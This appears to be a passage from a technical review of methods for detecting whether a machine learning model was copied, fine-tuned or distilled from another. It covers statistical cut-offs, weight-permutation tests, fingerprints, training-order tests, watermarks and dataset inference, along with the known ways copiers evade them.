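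Evidence from outside the test can matter as much as the cut-off. Suppose account records let the provider narrow its search to 1,000 suspect models, half of them derived. A test that flags 80% of derived models and 5% of others would then produce 400 correct accusations and 25 false ones, so 94% would be correct. When the provider screened everyone, only 14% of the same test's accusations were correct.

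Comparing one suspect model with many possible teachers also raises the chance of a false match. If an investigator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and the suspect was trained on none of the teachers, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Rawat and colleagues test whether the best of *K* candidates is far enough ahead of the runner-up, and multiply the p-value by *K* − 1. With four candidates, a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the 5% level.

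After this correction, a small study may be unable to reach significance even with a perfect match. With 50 shadow models and three comparisons, the lowest possible corrected p-value is 3/51, or 0.059, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. A provider that wanted at most a 5% chance of falsely accusing anyone among 1,000 suspects would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less for each accusation, which requires at least 19,999 decoy keys.

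### When no question can separate two models

Black-box tests also have a limit that better statistics cannot remove. Suppose that two models respond to every prompt with the same probabilities, although only one learned from the source. Any record of questions and answers is then equally probable under both models, even if the investigator bases each question on earlier answers. A test that uses only this record will flag both models equally often, so its true positive rate on one equals its false positive rate on the other.

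Models that are merely very similar are hard to separate for the same reason. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models, *A* and *B*, give to any set of answers to any prompt. After *q* questions,

$$|\Pr(\text{flag }A)-\Pr(\text{flag }B)|\le q\,\delta$$

If δ is 0.001, a test with 100 questions can flag the surrogate at most ten percentage points more often than the independent model.

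Simple systems can reach this limit. Two programs that always multiply correctly give the same answers no matter who wrote them, and two logistic regressions trained separately on the same data can too.

A language model trained on another model's outputs is unlikely to become undetectable by accident. It is trained on the teacher's answers to only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and it inherits some of the teacher's wording and mistakes. To escape detection, it would have to behave like a plausible independent model on every prompt, which means losing those traits while keeping the ability it gained from the teacher. Nikolić and colleagues note that disguising a fine-tuned copy this thoroughly would cost nearly as much as training a new model, which removes most of the reason for copying.

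Escaping one particular test is much easier. When Chang and colleagues continued to train their watermarked students on clean reasoning text, the black-box test's detection rate fell to 1% at a 1% false positive rate, no better than chance, while the students' scores on school mathematics rose by 2.4 points on average. A different test, which used the students' weights and the original training text, still detected 95% of them, so the extra training had not removed the watermark from the weights. Another black-box test might still have detected it.

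### Why a negative result does not clear a suspect

When Nikolić and colleagues' test finds no derivation, the suspect model may be independent, or the investigator may have used too few prompts. Sometimes a test fails to run at all. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), which studies whether the token counts that interfaces report can identify a model, classifies its results as informative, uninformative or error, so that it does not count a blocked request as a difference between two models. Rate limits, data policies and missing counts ruled out half of the model pairs in its final evaluation.

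A test can also miss distillation when the investigator's prompts cover a different subject from the training data. Chang and colleagues distilled 100 student models on mathematics and tested them at a 1% cut-off. They flagged all 100 when they used similar mathematics prompts and the most easily detected version of the watermark. They flagged 5 with coding prompts and 1 with general chat prompts, which is the number expected by chance.

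Stricter cut-offs protect more innocent developers from being flagged, but they make a negative result even weaker evidence of innocence. In the earlier group of 1,000 suspects, half of which are derived, a test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% leaves 595 models unflagged, of which 100 (17%) are derived. If a stricter cut-off lowers the false positive rate to 0.1% and the true positive rate to 45%, the derived share of the unflagged models rises to 36%.

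To argue that a suspect is independent, an investigator has to test the hypothesis that it learned from the source in some specified way. Chen and Du's distilled shadows provide a standard for this test. A suspect that scores below all of them probably did not train on the teacher's traces by the same recipe, but it may have used a different one. Suspects that Chen and Du trained on paraphrased traces scored between the two groups of shadows, so an investigator who relied on the distilled shadows alone would have wrongly cleared them.

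## Tests for redistributed and fine-tuned copies

Some surrogates contain the source model's own weights. Nikolić and colleagues describe a typical case: a start-up downloads a company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained it from scratch, which lets it ignore the licence. Licences for open models often set conditions, such as Meta's requirement that products using Llama 3 acknowledge it. But developers report the ancestry of their models themselves, and many do not. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts 2.9 million of them, and that more than 60% have no parent listed.

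Proving that a model's weights were copied is much easier than proving that it was trained on another model's outputs. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately are very unlikely to end up with similar weights in the same positions, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional lists of numbers and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A compressed copy of the open model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Comparing outputs rarely gives such a wide gap, because independent models often answer alike.

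### An exact test on the weights

Zhu and colleagues turn this resemblance into an exact p-value without using other models for comparison. Each layer of a language model contains a block of thousands of neurons, and reordering them leaves the outputs unchanged. The starting weights are random, with every order of the neurons equally likely, and standard training methods treat all neurons alike. Shuffling the neurons before training would therefore have produced the same final model with its neurons shuffled. A shuffled copy of the source is thus exactly as likely to result from training as the source itself, and statisticians call such copies exchangeable.

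The test makes many copies of the source with the neurons shuffled, then ranks the copies and the original by their similarity to the suspect. If the suspect is independent, the original is equally likely to take any rank. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy of the source, each of its neurons still resembles the source neuron in the same position, so the original ranks first. With 99 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

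Zhu and colleagues get much smaller p-values with a shortcut. They pair each neuron in the source with one in the suspect so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then measure how closely the pairing follows the original order:

$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here *h* is the number of neurons and *dᵢ* is the difference in position between neuron *i* and its partner. If neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with neurons 2, 1, 4 and 3, every difference is 1 and *r* = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. A perfect match gives *r* = 1. For independent models every pairing is equally likely, so four neurons would match perfectly one time in 24, and thousands of neurons would practically never do so. A standard formula converts *r* into a p-value for each layer, and another combines the p-values across layers.

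The p-value's validity depends on an assumption about how the developer trained the source model. It requires no assumptions about the suspect model, so the source's owner can rely on it without trusting the suspect's developer. The assumption would fail if, for example, the source's developer had used different learning rates for neurons in different positions.

Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all of them, often with p-values too small for the computer to store (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). One of the related models, Llemma, had started from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Comparing next-token probabilities worked less well. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to the first Llama, which is independent of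 it, than to CodeLlama, which descends from it. The weight test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2-70B.

They also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The weight tests did not identify either model as a copy of the other at any of four checkpoints. In the Pythia example, the output comparison gave a misleading result for this kind of pair.

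### When the copier disguises the weights

Someone who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the stolen model's neurons in a way that preserves its outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. In many current models, each neuron in the block computes a "gate" value and an "up" value from its input and multiplies them. They conjecture that any shuffle that preserves the outputs must move both values together. The test runs the same text through both models and pairs their neurons twice, once by gate values and once by up values. If the copier moved neuron 1 to position 7, both pairings should match 1 with 7. If the models are independent, the two pairings should agree only by chance.

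This test's p-values have not been proven exact, but across 141 pairs of independent models they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. For every related pair, they were extremely small. Zhu and colleagues then simulated a more determined copier. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced each of its 32 blocks in turn with a new block twice as wide. They trained each new block from random weights to imitate the old one. The test still linked every rebuilt block to Llama 2. This was a form of distillation, but each new block learned from the old block's complete internal output, which a customer of a chat service never sees.

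The second test can also compare individual parts of models. Meta has said it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues compared all 32 blocks of the larger model with all 28 of the smaller, using a cut-off of 0.0001. Chance alone should produce only about 0.09 false matches in these 896 comparisons. The matches indicated which blocks Meta had kept. In the first block, the 8,192 neurons of the smaller model matched neurons spread across all 14,336 in the larger one, so Meta had not just kept the first 8,192. Zhu and colleagues also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a different architecture from Mistral-7B, shares some but not all of its weights with that model.

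### Pruning, merging and long further training

Fingerprinting methods condense each model into a short description that investigators can store and compare. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six of these methods in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, using 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models from seven families. They treated a similarity of 0.5 or more as evidence that two models were related.

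| Fingerprint | What it compares | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, position by position | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering does not change | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activations | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Activations related to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
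| TrFP | How much each layer changes the activations | 100% | 100% |

(The PCS figures exclude compressed models that it cannot compare.)

The two weight fingerprints raised no false alarms but missed some heavily altered copies. PCS scores fell almost to zero when a developer had pruned whole structures out of Llama 2, and both methods gave lower scores to some models after long further training.

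Fingerprints based on activations had the opposite problem, because they made unrelated models look similar. Part of the cause was a bias in the usual similarity measure. With 200 prompts and 8,192 numbers per prompt, it gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976, while a corrected version gave 0.001. Even with the correction, unrelated trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike internally. Raising the cut-off would not fully solve this, because REEF with the corrected measure still rated Qwen3-1.7B as more similar to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

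TrFP, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, measures how the activations change from layer to layer. If *h*⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations entering layer *l*, its main quantity is

$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert}$$

The ratio ρ measures the size of a layer's change relative to its input. TrFP also records how ρ differs from the previous layer's value and how far the activations have moved in total. Reordering neurons affects none of these. The scores stayed close to 1 for six models fine-tuned from Llama 2, including Llemma, and were stable after pruning. Tang and colleagues report that the method also still works after merging and deliberate attempts to lower the score. Its perfect record on 770 pairs is weaker evidence than that number might suggest, because the pairs reuse the same 56 models.

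**Merged models.** Hobbyists and companies often combine several models by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir can work backwards from the result, because each merged weight *y* is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights *xᵢ*:

$$y\approx\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

If one parent has a weight of 2 and the other has 4 in the same position, a merged weight of 2.6 suggests a mixture of 70% of the first and 30% of the second. Real merges are noisier, so one tool fits the shares to hundreds of thousands of sampled weights. For a model whose author had published the shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were so alike. The tool also requires a list of possible parents, and if the true ones are missing, it may assign their shares to more distant ancestors.

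In a test on 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs, the tool made no errors, though a sample this small cannot rule out a false positive rate of almost 3%. In separate tests on two harder cases, the tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and gave no verdict on a copy compressed to four bits per weight, though it ranked the right parent first.

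**Models built with similar methods.** Two models can have similar weights even if neither was copied from the other. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measured the overall size of the weights in each layer and compared how it varied from the first layer to the last. Across more than 110 pairs, models fine-tuned from the same base scored highest. Models of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, came next, ahead of independent models. Models in a series share an architecture and a training pipeline, which is apparently enough to give their weights a similar profile. Only scores typical of a shared base therefore suggest copied weights, since a moderately high score could mean that two developers used similar methods.

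### Using the training order when the weights are hidden

If a copier offers the model only through an interface, the owner cannot inspect its weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that the owner can still prove a connection using a record of the order of the source model's training text. Training on a passage raises the probability the model assigns to it, and later updates to the weights gradually reverse part of that increase. By the end of training, the model therefore tends to predict recent training text slightly better than older text, and a fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern.

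The owner samples passages from the training data and obtains the suspect model's log-likelihood for each. Some passages are easier for any model to predict, so the owner subtracts an independent model's log-likelihood for the same passage. The owner then computes the rank correlation between these differences and the passages' positions in the training order. A copy should show a positive correlation, while an independent model should show none because the owner shuffled the data at random.

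The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. For a small correlation *r* over *n* passages, the test statistic is about *r*√*n*. With *r* = 0.01, 10,000 passages give a statistic of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16, which is too high to be useful evidence. A million passages give a statistic of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

The test's result also depends on the choice of independent model. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B-deduped against its own training order with 20 million tokens. The p-value was 0.21 with no subtraction, 0.008 when they subtracted Llama 3's log-likelihoods, and about 10⁻¹⁹ when they subtracted those of Pythia's separately trained twin.

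They then tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. For 25 of the 29 Pythia models, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less. The four exceptions were all among the smallest models, and three of them went undetected only after becoming much worse at predicting ordinary text. All 12 OLMo models had p-values below 10⁻⁴. The test could still detect the order of an OLMo model's first pass through the data after 2.3 trillion tokens of further pretraining, although this took 256 million tokens. The test also found what looks like a labelling mistake. The published Pythia-2.8B-deduped model matched the training order of the ordinary dataset, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and showed no sign of the deduplicated dataset's order.

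If an interface returns only text, the owner can estimate the probabilities by sampling. For OLMo-7B, one sampled reply per passage gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test on 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

If the owner can't query the suspect model, for instance because it runs a social media account, they can check whether the account's posts repeat phrases from late in the training data more often than phrases from early on. Even for an unmodified copy, this test needed over a million tokens to reach a median p-value of 0.025. A more sensitive method retrains the end of the source model several times on reshuffled data, then checks whether the original predicts the posts unusually well compared with the retrained versions. On very small models it needed only 320 tokens, but it stopped working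 after the copier fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as the original training had used.

All of these tests require the owner to have kept a record of the training order. To let outsiders check a result without seeing all the data, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only a harmless part of it, such as the Wikipedia pages.

### Next-token agreement

The test by Nikolić and colleagues counts matching next tokens. Anyone who can query the models can run it, because it needs neither weights nor training records. It uses random prompts that have no obvious continuation. Almost every model would complete "To be or not to" with "be", so a match there is weak evidence that the models are related.

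The test compares the suspect's rate of agreement with the source, *μ*, with its rate for each control model, *μᵢ*. With *T* prompts and an average rate of *μ̄*,

$$z_i=\frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}}$$

Suppose the suspect agrees with the source on 62% of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 59%, 48% and 45%. The lead over the closest control gives *z* = 1.37 and a p-value of 0.085. The other two leads have p-values far below 0.001. To allow for multiple comparisons, the test sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05. The p-value for the closest control is above 0.05, so the test reports no derivation. If the rates stayed the same over 3,000 prompts, *z* would rise to 2.38 and the p-value would fall to 0.009, so the test would report derivation.

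Testing with more prompts therefore identifies more real copies but also leads to more false accusations, as the results for two collections of published models show. Precision is the share of reported derivations that are real, and recall is the true positive rate.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
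| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

The larger models had 1 to 4 billion weights. The smaller ones had fewer than a billion and included specialised medical and coding models. The choice of controls affected the results far more than the number of prompts did. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. Nikolić and colleagues got similar accuracy from 500 prompts as from 3,000 ordinary ones by choosing those on which the known models disagreed most.

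A merged model can have several parents, so a search for the single closest model would miss some of them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly removes the candidate closest to the suspect until the rest are about equally close. The removed candidates form the set of likely parents. Under the method's assumptions, this set has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including every true parent among the candidates.

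These comparisons are easier to evade than the weight tests, because a copier can alter the outputs directly. Nikolić and colleagues mostly assume that the copier does not know how the test works. *Stemma* covers a copier who knows the general method but not the specific prompts, and who does not adapt the model to evade the test.

### Distillation without shared weights

A student model that starts from its own random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights, so Bin Adil and Aamir state that no method based on weights can detect distillation. A rival's model may have trained on millions of the provider's answers even if all weight-based tests find no match.

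Weight tests can link a student to its teacher if the student also started from the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues' second test linked GPT-2 to its distilled version, DistilGPT-2, with a value of about 10⁻⁶³. They classify the two models as dependent, which they define as having starting weights that were not independent.

The training-order test might in principle detect a student trained only on the source's text, because its null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the source's whole training run, and such a student is not. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested only models that inherited weights, and even there the correlations were tiny. A student would probably show even weaker correlations, since it learns only from the source's outputs.

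Next-token agreement could also reflect a teacher's influence, but Nikolić and colleagues designed and tested it for models derived by lighter changes such as fine-tuning. A student fine-tuned from an open model may still agree most with that model, so the test would identify the base model instead of the teacher.

Studies of weight fingerprints often count a match between a distilled model and its base as correct. Tang and colleagues include a distilled model in each of their seven families and label it as related to that family's base. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise groups Distill-Qwen with pruned and compressed copies of Qwen2.5. These labels are correct about the origin of the weights, but they don't identify the teacher.

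## Experiments on image classifiers and image generators

A model trained only on another model's outputs has its own weights, so the original model's owner has to look for evidence in how the new model responds. Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers, mostly between 2018 and 2022. Many of them used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. For *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for classifiers, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) needed only about an hour to train a CIFAR-10 model on one graphics processor. At that speed, a researcher can train dozens of surrogates and reference models and know how each was trained.

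### Backdoor watermarks

In 2018, Adi and colleagues proposed marking a classifier with a backdoor, a secret response that the owner trains into it. The owner collects abstract images unlike the classifier's usual inputs, gives each a random label, such as "truck" for an abstract painting, and fine-tunes the classifier until it outputs those labels. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the images and counts how many of the model's labels match the assigned ones.

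An unrelated ten-class model should match about 10 of 100 random labels by chance. Using 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 100 sets of secret images, Lukas and colleagues put the cut-off for a 5% false positive rate at about 15 matches.

Someone who takes the source's weights also gets the backdoor, although they may be able to remove it later. A surrogate trained from scratch on the source's outputs often doesn't acquire it, because the copier sends ordinary photographs, the source labels them normally, and nothing in the surrogate's training data concerns the abstract images. In their earlier paper on fingerprints, Lukas and colleagues note that Shafieinejad and colleagues (2019) used model extraction to defeat Adi's watermark and a similar one from IBM. The BERT copies that resembled their source on nonsense questions had been trained on its answers to nonsense, which made the resemblance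 more likely.

### Two watermarks designed to survive extraction

A watermark can reach a surrogate only through the answers that the copier collects. Jia and colleagues (2020) tried to tie the secret response to those answers with "entangled" watermarks. The owner adds a small pattern to pictures from one class and labels them as another. For example, cats with a white square in the corner are labeled "dogs". Ordinary training could teach the network to handle the square separately from everything else, so the owner adds a term to the training objective that pushes the network to represent the marked cats and the ordinary dogs alike. Jia and colleagues count two groups as entangled when the average distance between members of different groups is smaller than the average distance within each group. A copier who trains on the source's answers about ordinary dogs should then also learn some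 of the response to the square.

DAWN, which Szyller, Atli and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes some of a model's replies without changing the model. The service returns a random wrong label for a small share of queries and records which ones. If a copier sends 20,000 pictures and the service mislabels one in 200, the owner has a list of 100 pictures with wrong labels. A surrogate trained on the replies will have learned some of those labels, while a model that never saw the replies should repeat few of them.

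Because customers send different pictures, the list could also show whose account supplied the training data, which most tests of origin cannot do. But honest customers get wrong answers too. A copier might try to find the wrong answers by sending two slightly different versions of each picture, so DAWN gives similar pictures the same label.

### Eleven watermarks against 29 attacks

Lukas and colleagues tested these three watermarks and eight others in their 2021 survey. They collected 29 ways of altering or extracting a classifier and tried them on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted an attack as successful if the watermark fell below its cut-off and the surrogate lost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

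None of the eleven watermarks withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, a copier could remove any of them while losing less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any of the others lowered it by at most two.

Transfer learning, in which the copier takes a network already trained on other pictures and continues training it with the source's labels, was the most effective attack against most of the watermarks. It took about 40% of the time needed to train a new model for CIFAR-10, and about 25% for ImageNet. The entangled watermark survived when the copier trained a surrogate from scratch, but not when they used transfer learning.

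Only one attack removed DAWN on CIFAR-10, and Lukas and colleagues designed it for that purpose. In this attack, the copier submits several randomly cropped or flipped versions of each picture and averages the outputs. If DAWN mislabels one version, the others will probably still get the right label, so the error has little effect on the average.

The test conditions favoured the copier, who could use all of the owner's training pictures in the extraction attacks. A successful attack on ImageNet required at least 500,000 pictures, although 5,000 were enough for transfer learning on CIFAR-10. No single attack removed all eleven watermarks, so a copier who did not know which one the owner had used would have had to combine several. An owner might still catch a copier who took no precautions, but these schemes are obsolete as protection against one who expects a watermark. Later work on watermarks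 for text uses different methods.

### Adversarial examples that only surrogates share

Fingerprints avoid some of these problems because the owner does not have to change the model. Several fingerprints for classifiers use adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. For example, the classifier might label a picture "dog" when a person would still see a cat. To make one, the owner calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's output, then adjusts the pixels slightly to make the wrong label more likely.

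IPGuard, a fingerprint that Cao and colleagues published in 2019, uses adversarial examples close to the source's decision boundary, where a small change to a picture changes its label. The test relies on a copy having nearly the same boundary, which is not true of a surrogate trained from scratch. When Lukas and colleagues tried IPGuard on CIFAR-10, surrogates gave the expected label 17.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% for reference models.

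Other adversarial examples have the opposite fault, because they fool independent models as well as surrogates. A dishonest accuser could exploit such examples to frame an innocent developer. Lukas and colleagues therefore looked for pictures that fool the source and its surrogates but not reference models, which they call conferrable. For a picture *x* and a wrong label *t*, let Transfer be the share of a group of models that answer *t*. With surrogates $\mathcal{S}$ and reference models $\mathcal{R}$,

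$$\text{Confer}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{R},x;t)=\text{Transfer}(\mathcal{S},x;t)\,\bigl(1-\text{Transfer}(\mathcal{R},x;t)\bigr)$$

The score is 1 if every surrogate outputs *t* and no reference model does. It is 0 if all the models output *t* or none do.

To find such pictures, the owner trains 18 surrogates on the source's labels and 18 reference models on the true labels. The owner then adjusts a picture's pixels to raise its score, using the average predictions of each group, and keeps the picture if it scores at least 0.95. A picture can reach that score only if all 18 surrogates give it the same label and none of the reference models does. If one surrogate gives a different label, the score is at most 17/18 × 1 = 0.944, and if one reference model gives the same label as the surrogates, it is at most 1 × (1 − 1/18), which is also 0.944.

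Results were weaker on new models. Lukas and colleagues made pictures in which no pixel had changed by more than 1% of its range, and tested them on five surrogates and five reference models that had not been used to make them. The surrogates gave the expected label 85% of the time and the reference models 42% of the time, for a score of 0.49. Allowing changes of up to 15% raised the rate to 98% for the surrogates, but also to 75% for the reference models, and the score fell to 0.24.

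Even 42% is far more than the 10% expected from random guessing. Many of the pictures exploit mistakes that any classifier is prone to make, such as confusing cats with dogs or cars with trucks. Reference models trained on the source's training pictures also tend to have the same weaknesses as the source.

To check a suspect, the owner submits the fingerprint pictures and measures the error rate, the share of pictures that the suspect and the source label differently. For pictures changed by up to 2.5%, Lukas and colleagues set the cut-off at an error rate of 25%. A suspect that disagrees with the source on 20 of 100 pictures counts as a surrogate, while one that disagrees on 40 counts as a reference model.

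On ten new surrogates and reference models, the method reached an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. This test was harder than one with unrelated controls because the reference models, like the source, had trained on CIFAR-10, but it was too small to rule out a sizeable false positive rate. In another experiment, with 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures and several architectures, surrogates matched the source on 76% to 100% of the fingerprint, while reference models matched it on 34% to 61%.

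Transfer learning removed the fingerprint when the copier had CIFAR-10 pictures to train on. A network pretrained on ImageNet pictures passed 80% accuracy after one round of training on the source's labels. Lukas and colleagues suggest that this is too little training for the network to pick up the source's weaknesses. The fingerprint remained when the copier used similar pictures from another collection.

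Adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, was even more effective against the fingerprint. Surrogates trained this way gave the expected label for only 15% of the fingerprint, far less often than ordinary reference models did. Neither method made the surrogates less accurate than the source, which scored 89.3% on CIFAR-10. The surrogates scored 89.6% with transfer learning and 89.8% with adversarial training.

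Transfer learning is probably the greater problem in adapting this method to language models, because people usually distil into a pretrained model, as Rawat and colleagues did with all their students.

### Dataset inference

An owner can also check whether the suspect responds unusually to the source's training data. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) argue that every surrogate learns something, directly or indirectly, from that data. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundaries away from its training images, so changing its answer should take a larger alteration to a training image than to a new one. A surrogate should inherit some of this difference.

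They prove a version of this for a simple classifier. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1, some features that reveal the label, and *D* features of pure noise with variance σ². The classifier *f* computes a weighted sum of the features and answers according to its sign. The margin *y* · *f*(*x*) measures how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary. After one pass through the training set, the weights on the noise features are the sum of every training example's noise, each multiplied by its label. A training example therefore meets its own noise in the weights, which adds *D*σ² to its margin on average. A new example's noise is unrelated to the weights and adds nothing on average, so

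$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}[\,y f(x)\,]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\,y f(x)\,]=D\sigma^2$$

The difference is hard to see in a single example, because the noise of all the other training examples obscures it. With 900 noise features and 50,000 training examples, Maini and colleagues calculate that a guess about one example would be right only about 53% of the time. Averaging over many examples brings the difference out. Their theorem puts the probability of correctly judging the whole classifier at

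$$1-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt D}{2\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For *D* = 900 this is practically 1.

For real classifiers, the owner estimates the distance to the boundary by experiment. Starting from a picture, the owner adds random noise in small, equal steps until the label changes, and repeats this for 30 random directions. A small model, trained on the source's own responses, learns to tell from these distances whether a picture came from the private training set. The owner then measures the same distances on the suspect and tests whether private pictures score differently from public ones. Maini and colleagues obtained these approximate p-values using only ten private pictures and the suspect's labels:

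| Suspect | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy of the source | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Distilled from the source on its own training pictures | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Trained on the source's labels for other pictures | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent model | 0.675 | 1 |

(CIFAR-100 is a similar set of pictures with 100 classes.)

The evidence is weakest for the surrogate that a customer could train using only their own pictures and the source's labels for them. In most scenarios, though, fewer than 50 private pictures were enough for a p-value below 0.01. Testing 100 pictures takes up to 30,000 queries, and each picture the owner submits reveals part of the private data to the suspect's developer.

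**Independent models that fail the test.** The last row of the table depends on how Maini and colleagues chose their control. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that the independent model had trained on the same pictures used as the public comparison set. For a fairer experiment, they split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures at random and trained the source on one half and an independent model on the other. With ten private pictures, the test wrongly flagged the independent model with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, and using more pictures strengthened the evidence against it. On CIFAR-100 the p-value was about 0.01.

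The independent model had trained on neither the private pictures nor the public ones, so a sound test should have found no difference between the two sets. Szyller and colleagues attribute the error to models learning similar decision boundaries from similar data. Giving the small detection model more data or more layers did not help.

*Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) also reports a false accusation from the same kind of split, and warns that two companies could innocently end up with similar data by buying it from the same vendor. In *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features* (2021), the test also wrongly flagged an independent model in all three comparisons, even though the source and suspect had different architectures.

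Szyller and colleagues also found a gap between the theorem and the small number of pictures used in practice. For the simple classifier, with *m* training examples of which the owner submits *k*, they derive

$$\text{false positive rate}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

If *k* = *m*, this equals the error rate in Maini and colleagues' theorem, which suggests that the theorem's near-certainty depends on submitting the entire training set. With 50 of the 50,000 examples and the same 900 noise features, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 37%. Submitting more examples would reduce this kind of error but would not fix the false accusations on CIFAR-10, which were made with greater confidence as the number of pictures grew.

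Adversarial training can also let a copier evade dataset inference. Szyller and colleagues trained a model this way directly on the owner's pictures, which should be the easiest kind of theft to detect. The test did not flag it, with p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. Here the evasion reduced accuracy considerably, from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

Dataset inference, as first published, does not safely support an accusation unless the owner can show that others are unlikely to have similar data. The split experiment is still useful for checking newer tests, because it provides an independent model about as similar to the source as one could reasonably expect.

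### Picking the teacher of a classifier or an image generator

In more recent work, Shi and colleagues assume that the investigator has the student's weights and the candidate teachers' replies, but neither the owner's training data nor any other pictures to test the models on. They therefore train a generator to invent pictures that the student classifies with confidence. The pictures must also produce internal signals whose average and spread match those stored in the student from its training, which keeps the pictures close to the data that the student learned from. The investigator shows them to the student and to every candidate, and picks the candidate whose output probabilities are closest to the student's.

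On CIFAR-10 there were four candidate teachers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With 100 invented pictures, the method picked the right teacher for 87% of students. On ImageNet, with three candidates, it was right 75% of the time. A second way of comparing the outputs raised these figures slightly, to 89% and 79%. On CIFAR-10, invented pictures worked better than real training pictures when there were few of them (86% against 65% with ten of each), but real pictures did better with 100, at 95%. On ImageNet, real pictures did better however many were used (77% against 66% with ten of each).

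Shi and colleagues then applied the idea to text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description. They gave the student and each candidate teacher an empty description and the same starting noise, then measured how alike the resulting pictures looked. An empty description is a normal input for these models, because developers often leave out the text during training so that the model also learns to generate pictures without it. The test covered ten published students and three candidate teachers. It identified the right teacher 89% of the time with one picture per model, and every time with 50.

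This task was easier than it sounds. Five of the ten students came from the same teacher, Stable Diffusion XL, so always guessing that model would have been correct half the time. Three others were made by removing blocks from the teacher and then training further, so they probably kept some of its weights.

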